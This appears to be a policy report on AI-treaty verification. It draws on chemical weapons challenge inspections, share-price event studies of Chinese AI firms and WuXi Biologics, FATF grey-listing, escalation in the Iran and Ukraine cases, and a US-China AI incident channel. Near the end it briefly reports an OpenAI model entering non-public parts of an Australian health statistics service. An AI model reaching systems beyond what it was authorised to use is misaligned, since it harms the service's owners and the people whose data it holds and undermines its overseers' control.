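A state doesn't have to go through these steps before it requests a challenge inspection. It can name any site in another member state, declared or not, and must supply the information behind its concern. The request goes to the OPCW's Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that it is complete and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The suspected state has to let them in. According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the suspected state agrees.

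Under the rules on managed access, the host must let inspectors see enough to establish the facts about the suspected breach, but it may shield sensitive equipment and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. Tucker reports that the organisers of trial inspections at British government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

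The British trials also showed how easily a host can make a bad impression. When a site's staff seemed too helpful, the inspectors felt led and became suspicious. Shielding a lot can also reflect badly on a host, because the inspectors' final report, which every member state receives, must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. A state could therefore have its restrictions on record even if the inspection produced no finding against it.

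The chemical weapons treaty's Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has 12 hours to decide, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the other 39 members vote to stop it. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Council must instead agree by consensus before an inspection can begin. The chemical weapons rule makes it hard for a suspect's friends to block an inspection, but it also makes it hard to stop an abusive request.

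A vote to stop the inspection may do little to protect an innocent state's reputation. By the time the Council votes, its members have seen the accusation, and if they stop the inspection, the state loses its chance to show that it has complied. An innocent state with few secrets at the site might prefer to be inspected.

After the inspection, the Council considers whether there was a breach, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, the Council must examine whether it should bear any of the financial cost of the inspection, but doesn't have to impose a charge. The article doesn't provide for compensation for a damaged reputation or lost trade, the kind of harm that China complained of in 1993.

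### Why states have left them unused

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. Tucker found no requests in the treaty's first five years. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the procedure was still unused when the OPCW set up its fact-finding work in Syria in 2014. There is no public record of a request since. Yet member states have asked the OPCW's staff more than once to be ready to carry out a challenge inspection, according to a note by the organisation (OPCW, 2025).

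Stigma is one possible reason. In 2002 John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, complained that some states were describing challenge inspections as close to an abuse of political power. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, says the organisation avoided the word "non-compliance" even for states that had plainly failed to pass the required laws, because the word would create animosity. It treated these failures as gaps in implementation and offered help. Years without a challenge inspection probably make the stigma worse. If governments never requested one over earlier suspicions, observers will assume that the first state to face one must have done something exceptional, or that its accuser is unusually hostile.

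But a wish to spare the accused can't explain what the United States did. Tucker notes that it repeatedly and publicly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. Cuba did the same to the United States over the American base at Guantánamo Bay. A government that has already made its accusation in public adds little stigma by asking for inspectors. Something about the inspection itself must have deterred these accusers, probably some disadvantage to them.

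Requesting an investigation can expose intelligence sources, because the accuser has to supply the information behind its concern. It can also provoke retaliation, since any state that makes a request may soon receive one. The United States, for example, would have had to consider a possible visit to Guantánamo or one of its own military laboratories. Tucker lists both concerns, along with ordinary politics.

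The accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find evidence as clear as filled munitions, and more likely to find anomalies that would need interpretation. A government can repeat an accusation for years without requesting an inspection, but if it requests one and nothing is found, it may lose credibility, as the United States did over the Yinhe. After that search, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said he feared it would make everyone "super-cautious". Fear of finding nothing fits the American accusations against Iran well, but this explanation is an inference, because governments rarely publish their reasons for not requesting an inspection.

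Syria, which joined the convention under threat of American military action after the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, provides a partial test. The Executive Council told the OPCW's staff to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council had no power to stop such an inspection, yet according to Trapp, no state ever used this procedure either. Fear that the Council would block a request therefore can't have been the main obstacle. Syria also had little reputation left to protect. Trapp thinks that states saw too much political risk in the formal procedures, and that a failed inspection could have damaged them.

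States have also used other ways to pursue a suspicion. In Syria, the OPCW worked through a fact-finding mission and a team that examined the country's declaration, both with the Syrian government's consent. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which agent the attackers had used. The United Kingdom took similar routes in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026. It backed Ukraine's own report on Russian use of riot control agents, called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and asked Sudan to investigate the allegations against itself.

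These channels partly explain why challenge inspections go unused, but apart from the work on Syria's declaration, they were all used in cases of actual or alleged use of chemicals. They help less with a hidden factory, which is what challenge inspections are for. States may also use these channels because they are reluctant to request an inspection, and the channels have drawbacks of their own. Trapp points out that member states had not negotiated terms of reference for the Syrian missions, which depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. This left the missions open to accusations of bias.

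On balance, the record suggests that the risks to the accuser have mattered more than the stigma to the accused. The two are connected, because an accusation serious enough to stigmatize the accused can also badly hurt an accuser who turns out to be wrong. A similar procedure for AI could go unused because of that risk, even if it protected the inspected party's secrets well.

### Making a check less damaging

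Routine inspections avoid much of the problem because nobody has to make an accusation. Trapp compares chemical inspectors' methods to statistical spot checks. The OPCW's routine visits to declared plants can find problems without singling out the plant's owner. An AI authority could visit every declared data centre once a year, or make a fixed number of visits to each country.

A fixed quota of inspections hides suspicion better than a ceiling does. Under the ceiling of 20 inspections a year in the draft by Scher and colleagues, if visits rose from 2 to 15, everyone would know that the coalition had become suspicious. If every state always received 20, nobody could infer anything from the number. However, a quota doesn't hide suspicion of an undeclared site. When inspectors visit a warehouse that isn't on any list, it is obvious that someone suspects it.

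Random selection has a similar weakness, because outsiders may be able to tell which visits are random. At Dammam, the American experts revealed their suspicion by going straight to one container. To hide a tip about a particular server room, inspectors would have to give the same notice, bring the same team and follow the same route as on any other visit, which would waste part of their time. The pattern of visits can also reveal suspicion. If the authority picks 20% of companies at random each quarter, a given company will be picked three or more times in only about 3% of years, so observers would reasonably see a third visit in a year as a sign of suspicion.

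Secrecy about the reasons also lets the authority harass a company it dislikes and claim that it chose the company at random. An independent auditor could guard against this by holding the sealed list of random picks, checking that the authority drew it fairly, and publishing only the totals. If the auditor published the whole list, anyone could identify the investigated companies missing from it as suspects.

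A public clearance can help if the people who heard the accusation also hear the clearance and learn how thorough the inspection was. A statement that the inspectors would have found a breach of this kind nine times out of ten is much more useful than "We found no evidence." Having the accuser's own experts present also helps, and was the Yinhe editorial's reason for trusting the result. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accusing state send an observer if the host agrees. For an AI developer, though, an observer from a rival state would be one more person who might take its secrets.

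If the investigation has stayed secret, a public clearance would create the stigma it should remove, so the authority should let the company decide whether to publish the result. But once most cleared companies publish, people will start to wonder about any company that is known to be under investigation and doesn't.

Penalizing accusers could reduce the number of false accusations, but penalizing every false alarm might also stop honest accusers from reporting their suspicions. In the example with 1,000 companies, 98 of the 114 checks were false alarms, so an honest accuser would pay about six penalties for each violator it exposed. The convention's approach is better because it charges accusers only for abuse, such as inventing evidence. Under such a rule, the United States would probably not have had to pay for the Yinhe search, since it had several sources and, if Tkacik remembered correctly,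 the container was on the manifest.

Abuse can be hard to prove because the accuser may refuse to share the intelligence that would show whether it acted in good faith. Politics can also prevent a finding of abuse. Trapp explains that the Executive Council normally decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. If that rule applies here, 14 members can block a finding by withholding their votes. One alternative is to make each accuser put down a deposit and return it unless an independent panel finds that the request was made in bad faith. The deposit would have to grow with the accuser's means, because a sum large enough to worry the United States would prevent most other states from making a request.

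## How share prices react to an investigation

Investors can sell shares in a company under suspicion within minutes, while its customers may take months to leave. Investors' reactions are also easier to study than most reputational damage, because share prices are public and economists have a standard way to estimate how much of a price change a particular announcement caused.

### The event study

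An event study estimates what a share would have earned without the announcement and subtracts this from what it actually earned. The difference is the abnormal return. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which applies the method to US fines on banks, uses a formula equivalent to:

A = R − (α + βM)

- A is the abnormal return.
- R is the share's actual return that day.
- M is the return on the whole market, usually measured by a share index.
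- β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market.
- α is the share's average daily return apart from the market's influence, and is usually close to zero.

The analyst estimates α and β from about a year of returns before the announcement. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5, and the share falls 8% on a day when the market falls 2%. The expected return is −3%, so the abnormal return is −5%. If the news takes several days to spread, the analyst adds up the abnormal returns for those days.

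How much a share price seems to react to an investigation depends heavily on what it is compared with. In September 2026 China's securities regulator finished investigating two founders of Tigermed, a company that runs drug trials, and proposed warnings and fines of 500,000 yuan each. According to 經濟通's *《鍾之日記》恒指反覆向上，醫藥全線造好*, Tigermed's shares rose 7.7% on the next trading day, while the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, rose 0.5%. Five similar companies rose by about 7% on average that day, after Goldman Sachs published an optimistic report on their industry. Tigermed beat that average by less than one percentage point, so relief that the case was over may explain much less of its rise than the comparison with the Hang Seng suggests.

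### The fall in Chinese AI shares

On 22 September 2026, The Information reported that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over Anthropic's claim that they had relayed users' requests to its models. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the regulator summoned all seven companies named in Anthropic's report but soon concentrated on these two. Zaobao's *深度求索和月之暗面据报遭调查 中国AI企业股价下跌* adds that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was. The regulator had not decided on any penalty.

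These were low-level responses, although the regulator can also order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no publicly traded shares, so the investigation's effect on them cannot be measured by share price. The measurable reaction was in the Hong Kong share prices of other Chinese AI companies on 23 September. The regulator had reportedly summoned seven companies, including four of these but not Tencent, which also develops AI models.

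The table combines Zaobao's afternoon prices with closing prices from The Standard's *Hang Seng Index closes below 25,000 points, Alibaba down 4pc* (2026) and, for Tencent, 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.01% 智谱跌超12%* (2026). The last column subtracts the Hang Seng's closing fall of 1.01%. This is equivalent to an event study that assumes α = 0 and β = 1.

| Company | Reportedly summoned? | Fall at 3:05 pm | Fall at the close | Closing fall beyond the index |
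|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Yes | 12.13% | 12.4% | 11.4 points |
| MiniMax | Yes | 6.15% | about 4% | about 3 points |
| Alibaba | Yes | 4.36% | 4.4% | 3.4 points |
| Xiaomi | Yes | 3.16% | 3.8% | 2.8 points |
| Tencent | No | 2.44% | over 2% | over 1 point |

On average, the four summoned companies fell about 5 points more than the index, and Tencent fell just over 1 point more. Zhipu accounts for much of the difference, because the other three fell only about 3 points more than the index on average.

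The size of the fall also depends on when it is measured, since MiniMax recovered about a third of its loss between 3:05 pm and the close. The index is an imperfect benchmark because it includes Alibaba and Xiaomi, whose own falls helped pull it down.

Tencent's fall suggests that an investigation can hurt a company that isn't part of it. In The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*, Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, attributed the fall to investors being "afraid" that Beijing would scrutinise the whole industry more closely. He said nobody knew how far the regulation would go.

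### What one day's prices cannot show

Other news could explain much of the fall. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI both released cheaper models. 东方财富网's *港股反弹“熄火”？* (2026) links Zhipu's fall to these releases and doesn't mention the investigation. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to use than its predecessor, and that two new OpenAI models cost half as much as the previous series. Cheaper competition would hurt Zhipu more than Tencent, because Zhipu depends on selling its models, while Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and other services. We would therefore expect Zhipu to fall further than Tencent under either explanation.

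Tencent's share price fell on 23 September, but it had risen 5% the day before. Some investors may have been taking profits, so the fall might have had little to do with the regulator.

Zhipu's shares also move sharply without any investigation. They fell 28.49% on 17 July, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), and 9% on 14 September, when the company announced that it was selling new shares. If Zhipu's abnormal returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, a fall of at least 11.4 points (about 1.6 standard deviations) would happen on about one ordinary trading day in 20. An analyst with only one such fall to study can't confidently rule out chance.

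An event study can also underestimate the effect. *Law on the Market?* (2015), which examines share prices around US Supreme Court decisions, explains that a price already reflects what investors expect. If investors had thought since Anthropic's report of 10 September that an investigation was 50% likely, and an investigation would reduce Zhipu's value by 10%, about half of that loss would have occurred before 23 September and would not be included in the one-day fall.

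Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because more unrelated news arrives. Zhipu had closed at HK$721 on 14 September, and on 20 October it fell below HK$500, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026). 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that three days later Zhipu rose more than 8% and MiniMax nearly 17%, after an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to license their models abroad. That news concerned export rules, so it didn't show that the regulator had cleared DeepSeek of leaking data.

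The investigation probably contributed to the fall on 23 September, since shares across the industry dropped on the first trading day after the report. But the prices don't show how much of the fall the investigation caused, or what would have happened to DeepSeek or Moonshot if investors had been able to sell their shares.

### WuXi Biologics and the Unverified List

The cause is clearer in the case of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for others. On 7 February 2022 the US Commerce Department added two of its subsidiaries to the Unverified List, along with 31 other Chinese organisations. BioPharma-Reporter's *US adds WuXi Biologics subsidiaries to ‘unverified list’ of exporters* (2022) explains that the list is for companies whose legitimacy the department has been unable to confirm through an end-use check, a visit to see how a buyer uses American goods. US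 exporters must follow extra procedures before shipping to a listed company, but they can still sell to it.

The "unverified" status means that a check is missing, not that the company was found to have misused anything. WuXi said American officials had been unable to visit for two years because of Covid-19, according to BioSpace's *WuXi’s Shares Plunge as Commerce Dept. Adds it to “Unverified List”*. The company welcomed an inspection and expected very little effect on its imports.

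Investors reacted far more strongly. *Wuxi Biologics Halts Trading After Shares Plunge by Record 32%* (Lin and Gu, 2022) reports that the company's shares fell by as much as 32% on 8 February and were at HK$62.25, about 23% below the previous close, when the company had trading halted. Malay Mail (2022) put the loss of market value at HK$77 billion. Shares in WuXi AppTec, a sister company, also fell.

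The company's explanation did not restore the share price that week. By Thursday the shares had fallen to HK$57.05, down 28% since the start of the week, according to Awesome Capital's *Wuxi Biologics Shares Fall Further on Uncertain Outlook* (2022). They would have had to rise by about 41% to return to their level before the listing, about HK$80.60. BioCentury's *WuXi Biologics sees quick resolution to U.S. action* (2022) suggested that investors might have been worried more about geopolitics than about the company. They could reasonably have feared that harsher American restrictions would follow.

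The company's chief executive expected the listing to last at most a couple of months, but it lasted eight. American officials completed their check of the subsidiary in the city of Wuxi in June, and the department removed that subsidiary from the list on 7 October, according to WuXi Biologics (2022). The share price in October would not show how much of the loss the removal had reversed, because eight months of other news had also affected it.

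An AI authority could easily create a similar status for a data centre that its inspectors have been unable to visit. The owner might lose more from being on such a list than from an inspection, even one that exposed some of its secrets. The authority could reduce this loss by setting itself a deadline for the visit and automatically removing the company from the list if inspectors missed it. A company that caused the delay, for example by refusing the visit, should stay on the list.

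### What grey-listing does to countries

Countries don't have a share price, but investors can move money out of them or stop sending it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have agreed to fix them under increased monitoring. The FATF reserves its black list for countries that don't cooperate, and it asks other states to take measures against them. Grey-listing itself doesn't forbid any transactions.

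*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which had been on the grey list. It estimates that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%.

The weaknesses that put a country on the list may also drive investors away. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables that could influence capital flows, such as interest rates and credit ratings, and used a statistical technique called lasso to select the most relevant ones. Their main estimate covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With one quarter on each side, the estimated fall was 4.8%. They had few cases to learn from, because grey-listing accounted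 for only about 0.7% of their observations.

Kida and Paetzold found that inflows recovered fairly quickly in their simpler before-and-after comparison. They suggest that investors may overreact at first, while unsure how others will respond, and then correct themselves.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect, 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. This is probably partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made while the FATF was evaluating the country. Looking only at the sudden change around the publication date, they found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

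They also found that leaving the list reversed only 40% to 70% of the effect. If inflows had fallen by 2% of quarterly GDP, they would still be 0.6% to 1.2% of quarterly GDP lower than before the listing. This is probably because foreign banks end their relationships with banks in a listed country to avoid the cost of extra checks, and restoring those relationships is expensive. The FATF can't make foreign banks restore them when it removes a country from the list.

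Earlier studies were less consistent, and several found little or no effect on some kinds of financial flow. Grey-listing also differs from a suspected breach because the FATF lists a country only after an evaluation has found real weaknesses. Research on how investors respond to this mild public measure therefore can't show how they would treat a country that had complied all along.

### Justified repricing, damage and transfers

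A fall in price is not necessarily a mistake by investors, even if the company later turns out to be innocent. Take a share that is worth HK$100 if the company has complied and HK$60 if it is a violator. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 2% of all companies were violators, but the figure was 14% among those the authority checked. Before the check, investors should value the share at:

0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 60 = HK$99.20

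Once they hear about the check, they should value it at:

0.86 × 100 + 0.14 × 60 = HK$94.40

This fall of about 5% is a justified repricing of risk. If inspectors then clear the company completely, the price should rise to HK$100. But if an important customer has left because of the suspicion and the share settles at HK$97, the HK$3 difference is lasting damage. An authority that used the lowest price to measure the harm to an innocent company would exaggerate that harm, because the temporary fall was larger than the lasting damage.

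By the same reasoning, the HK$77 billion that WuXi lost does not measure the listing's cost to society. Part of it reflected a risk of further American restrictions that investors had good reason to consider. The incomplete recovery of countries that leave the grey list is better evidence of lasting damage, because some of the money does not return even after the official reason for caution has gone.

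Even a mistaken fall in a share's price is partly a transfer between investors. If someone sells the share at HK$94.40 and it later settles at HK$97, the buyer gains the HK$2.60 that the seller would have made. This may be very unfair to the seller, but society is no poorer. Similarly, money that leaves a grey-listed country usually goes to another country, so the world loses less than the grey-listed country does.

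A transfer can still lead to a real loss if it changes what a company does. On 14 September Zhipu announced a sale of about 22 million new shares at HK$714 each, to raise HK$15.7 billion. If it had waited and sold the same number of shares at a price 12.4% lower, it would have raised about HK$1.9 billion less. The buyers would have gained that amount by paying less for their shares. Society would have lost something only if Zhipu had then cancelled useful research or other worthwhile projects.

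An authority comparing the costs of its responses should therefore look beyond share prices. It should ask whether the company lost customers who would otherwise have stayed, paid more to borrow, or gave up a project, and how much of this harm lasted after the suspicion ended. A share price can suggest that such losses occurred, but it also reflects transfers and justified fear of punishment.

### Secrecy, timing and insider trading

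When the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigates a company for fraud, investors learn of it only if the company's managers disclose it, according to *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2021). This secrecy spares many innocent companies a fall in their share price. It also makes the harm from investigations harder to study, because researchers who rely on news reports will miss those that were never made public.

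But some people always know about a secret investigation, and they can profit from it. Someone who knew on 22 September that Zhipu's shares were about to fall could have borrowed and sold HK$10 million of them, then bought them back at the next day's closing price for about HK$8.8 million. The HK$1.2 million profit would have come from buyers who didn't know what the seller knew. Officials, lawyers and employees of a company under investigation all have this opportunity, and they don't need to trade that company's shares. An employee of DeepSeek, for example, could have bet against Zhipu.

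Event studies can help detect such trading. *Insider trading in the run-up to merger announcements* (2020) looks for abnormal returns in the 30 days before companies announce a takeover. An authority could do the same with its own cases, and repeated price falls just before its announcements would suggest someone was leaking. They wouldn't prove it, because investors sometimes guess correctly. Kida and Paetzold found that capital began to leave some countries a few quarters before grey-listing. This fits the idea that domestic investors knew more than foreign ones, but the FATF's evaluations also gave investors warning.

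A well-timed announcement lets everyone learn the news before they trade. WuXi's shares fell while the market was open, and the halt announced in the company's *Trading Halt* (2022) notice took effect only at 10:51 am. The company published a statement before trading resumed the next morning, but people who sold in the first hours had to decide without it. The US government could have avoided this by warning the exchange in time to halt trading before the market opened. An earlier halt would not have prevented the loss, since the shares kept falling after trading resumed.

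The content of the announcement also affects share prices. In September the Chinese regulator's intentions reached investors through unnamed sources, and Mironov's comments suggest that uncertainty about the scope made the fall worse. A short official statement saying which companies were under investigation, what stage the inquiry had reached and what kind of breach was suspected might have protected Tencent. It would also have confirmed that DeepSeek and Moonshot were under suspicion, though the suspicion might turn out to be false.

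Secrecy is hardest to defend when outsiders need the information to protect themselves. Investors who buy during a secret investigation may pay too much, but the people who sell to them gain the same amount. But if Moonshot really did send its customers' requests to Anthropic, those customers might have sent more confidential information each day the investigation stayed secret. A police force whose passwords had leaked, for example, would need to change them at once.

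The regulator could warn the affected customers privately without informing the market. This can work with a few customers. But if the relaying was as extensive as Anthropic alleges, the warning might have to go to thousands of people, and some of them would probably trade on it or tell a reporter. In that case, the regulator should make a public announcement outside trading hours. Until then, it can keep a list of everyone who knows about the investigation and forbid them to trade shares in any company the news could affect.

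## How rival states read a request, an inspection or a finding

Investors who fear the effects of an investigation sell their shares, but a government that fears them can expel inspectors, impose tariffs or prepare for war. It often has to react without knowing why the other side acted. A mild step can make a dispute worse if it looks like preparation for a harsher one, if the accuser has spoken too publicly to back down, or if a refusal to answer is taken as new evidence of guilt.

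### How a mild step escalates

A government that plans to attack a site wants to know what is inside and needs a reason it can give in public. An inspection can provide both, so it is more likely than other governments to demand one. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is planning severe action. Suppose also that a rival with such plans would demand an inspection 80% of the time, and a rival without them 20% of the time. When a demand arrives, the state should raise its estimate to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. Its alarm is reasonable, although most demands would come from rivals with no such plans. If both kinds of rival were equally likely to demand an inspection, the estimate would stay at 5%.

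Publicity makes it harder for the accuser to stop. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home, a loss that Fearon calls an audience cost. In his model, each of two states in a dispute can escalate, back down or fight. Backing down at time t costs a state a(t), which grows as the crisis goes on. If fighting is worth w to that state, a negative number because war is costly, the state prefers fighting to backing down once:

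a(t) > −w

For example, if w is −10 and the audience cost grows by 2 a week, then after five weeks the government would rather fight than back down. The same reasoning applies to sanctions, but because they are much less damaging to the government than war, it can sooner reach the point where it would rather impose them than back down.

Audience costs also make public threats more credible than private ones, because a government that is bluffing has more to lose from a public threat. An accusation differs from a threat because the accuser can later say that it has learned something new. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz report survey experiments in which Americans judged a president less harshly for backing down if he cited new information. An inspection that clears the accused gives the accuser that excuse, although some American officials declined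 to use it after the search of the Yinhe.

If the rules require a party to answer a request, refusing can escalate a dispute even when the refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Staying silent is then a separate breach, which the authority can prove without an inspection. Missing a deadline has the same effect, even if a slow ministry caused the delay.

### Iran in June 2025

The dispute between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency began when the agency asked Iran to explain traces of uranium that inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The agency did not consider Iran's explanations credible. On 12 June 2025 its 35-member Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the agency inspect Iran's nuclear material. Israel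 attacked Iran early the next morning.

The vote was a formal finding, not a low-level response, but it rested largely on how Iran had answered years of earlier low-level responses. The agency never had to prove that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi, the agency's head, said after the attack began that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the vote may not have triggered it, although the order of events suggests that it did. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and had first set it for the end of April 2025. Israeli officials said agents had brought drones into Iran well in advance. The United States began withdrawing embassy staff from Iraq on 11 June, a day before the vote. President Trump's two-month deadline for Iran to reach a nuclear deal had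 also just expired, which explains the timing at least as well as the Board's decision does.

The vote almost certainly did not cause the attack, though it may have made it easier to defend in public. Nobody can smuggle weapons into a country and train pilots for such an operation overnight. Netanyahu did have an interest in presenting the attack as carefully planned, and ordering preparations is not the same as deciding to strike.

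Iranian officials saw a connection anyway, and accused Grossi of giving Israel a pretext and making his agency a partner in the war. Shortly before the attack, Iranian media had also published what they said were captured Israeli documents, and claimed that these showed the agency passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. Independent evidence for the claim is lacking, and Israel had other sources, including a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents that its agents stole in 2018. The agency itself had complained in its report of 31 May that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential agency documents.

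The vote alone led Iran to escalate, but Iran suspended cooperation with the agency only after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. On 12 June, before the bombing, Iran announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Parliament passed the law suspending cooperation on 25 June, the president put it into force on 2 July, and the inspectors left two days later.

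Refusals continued to lead to new measures. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began a process to restore United Nations sanctions, partly because Iran was not cooperating. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a way to resume inspections, but the sanctions returned at the end of the month. On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. The agency then knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before the first vote, and its members had more reason to fear what Iran might be doing with it.

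A compliant state that watched this case could conclude that inspectors' reports help attackers, even if the reports did not cause this attack, and it would then be less willing to admit inspectors to a data centre. Proof that the attack was already planned would not remove this concern, because a government deciding whether to open a site cares about what a future attacker might do with the inspection results.

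### Ukraine's questions to Russia

In February 2022 Ukraine used one of the mildest procedures in European security. The Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness agreed by members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lets a state ask another about "unusual military activities" and requires a reply within 48 hours. If the state that asked isn't satisfied with the reply, it can call a meeting, which must also take place within 48 hours.

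On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activities near the border and in occupied Crimea, but Russia did not. Two days later Ukraine called a meeting of Russia and the other members, and Russia stayed away. Russia maintained that it could move troops on its own territory as it liked, and it invaded on 24 February.

The refusal by itself was weak evidence that Russia would invade, though it seems damning in hindsight. Ukraine had used the same procedure during a Russian build-up in April 2021. Russia stayed away from that meeting too, and did not invade that spring. A government that only wanted to frighten Ukraine would also have had a reason to keep its intentions unclear. The size and position of the Russian force were much better evidence.

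The refusal showed that Russia would not take an easy opportunity to calm its neighbours. If the troops had been on an exercise, Russia could have named the units and given a return date, which other states could have checked by satellite. Ukraine gave all the members a dated record that it had asked for an explanation and received none, without exposing an informant or accusing Russia of a breach.

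There is no sign that the question provoked Russia, which had assembled its force before Ukraine asked. The case suggests that a narrow question under an agreed procedure carries little risk of escalation, even in a severe crisis. It also shows that such a question can't stop a government that has decided to attack.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to build something similar for AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it expects the next exchange "by" November rather than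 "in" November.

Neither statement defines an incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said each government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

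Experts who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

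A low threshold would produce more alerts, and each one could show a rival a weakness in a company's security. But frequent alerts would also seem more ordinary. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years, so any message on it would suggest a crisis.

One country could mistake another's accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would reassure the other if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure. A quick admission could help, since a state carrying out a secret attack would normally want to hide it. But an admission would not prove that the breach was an accident, because an attacker could make the same claim.

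Governments may not know about an accident in time to report it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, and many of its technical experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal records. If a Chinese hospital's systems failed and Washington said nothing, Beijing might suspect American officials of concealing an accident they hadn't heard about.

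The public descriptions also cover only a government's warnings about its own models, not whether one government could use the channel to ask about the other's suspected breach. Such a question would be harder to send than a warning because it implies suspicion. It would also be harder to answer, since the reply could confirm what the asking government's spies had found.

### Accusations, summits and the November talks

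Relations between the US and China were already tense when they agreed on the channel. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

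Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, in New York and announced on 20 September that the AI dialogue had begun. China's Commerce Ministry later confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during their latest round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The sequence shows that cooperation can survive a public accusation, but not that the accusation was harmless. Both governments had strong reasons to keep talking, including a trade truce. The agencies had also accused companies of the copying and said only that Beijing was probably aware of it, which made it easier for China's leaders to deny involvement and keep cooperating. An accusation that Xi's government had ordered the copying would have been harder to set aside.

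Harsher measures did follow. On 1 December, according to 世界新聞網, China's Commerce Ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investment firms over the alleged theft of trade secrets. If this account is right, the September accusation and the sanctions concerned similar conduct, and the accusation may have been a step towards the sanctions. But not every new American restriction that autumn resulted from the accusation. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* links closer scrutiny of chip exports to a dispute over Nvidia, the American chip maker.

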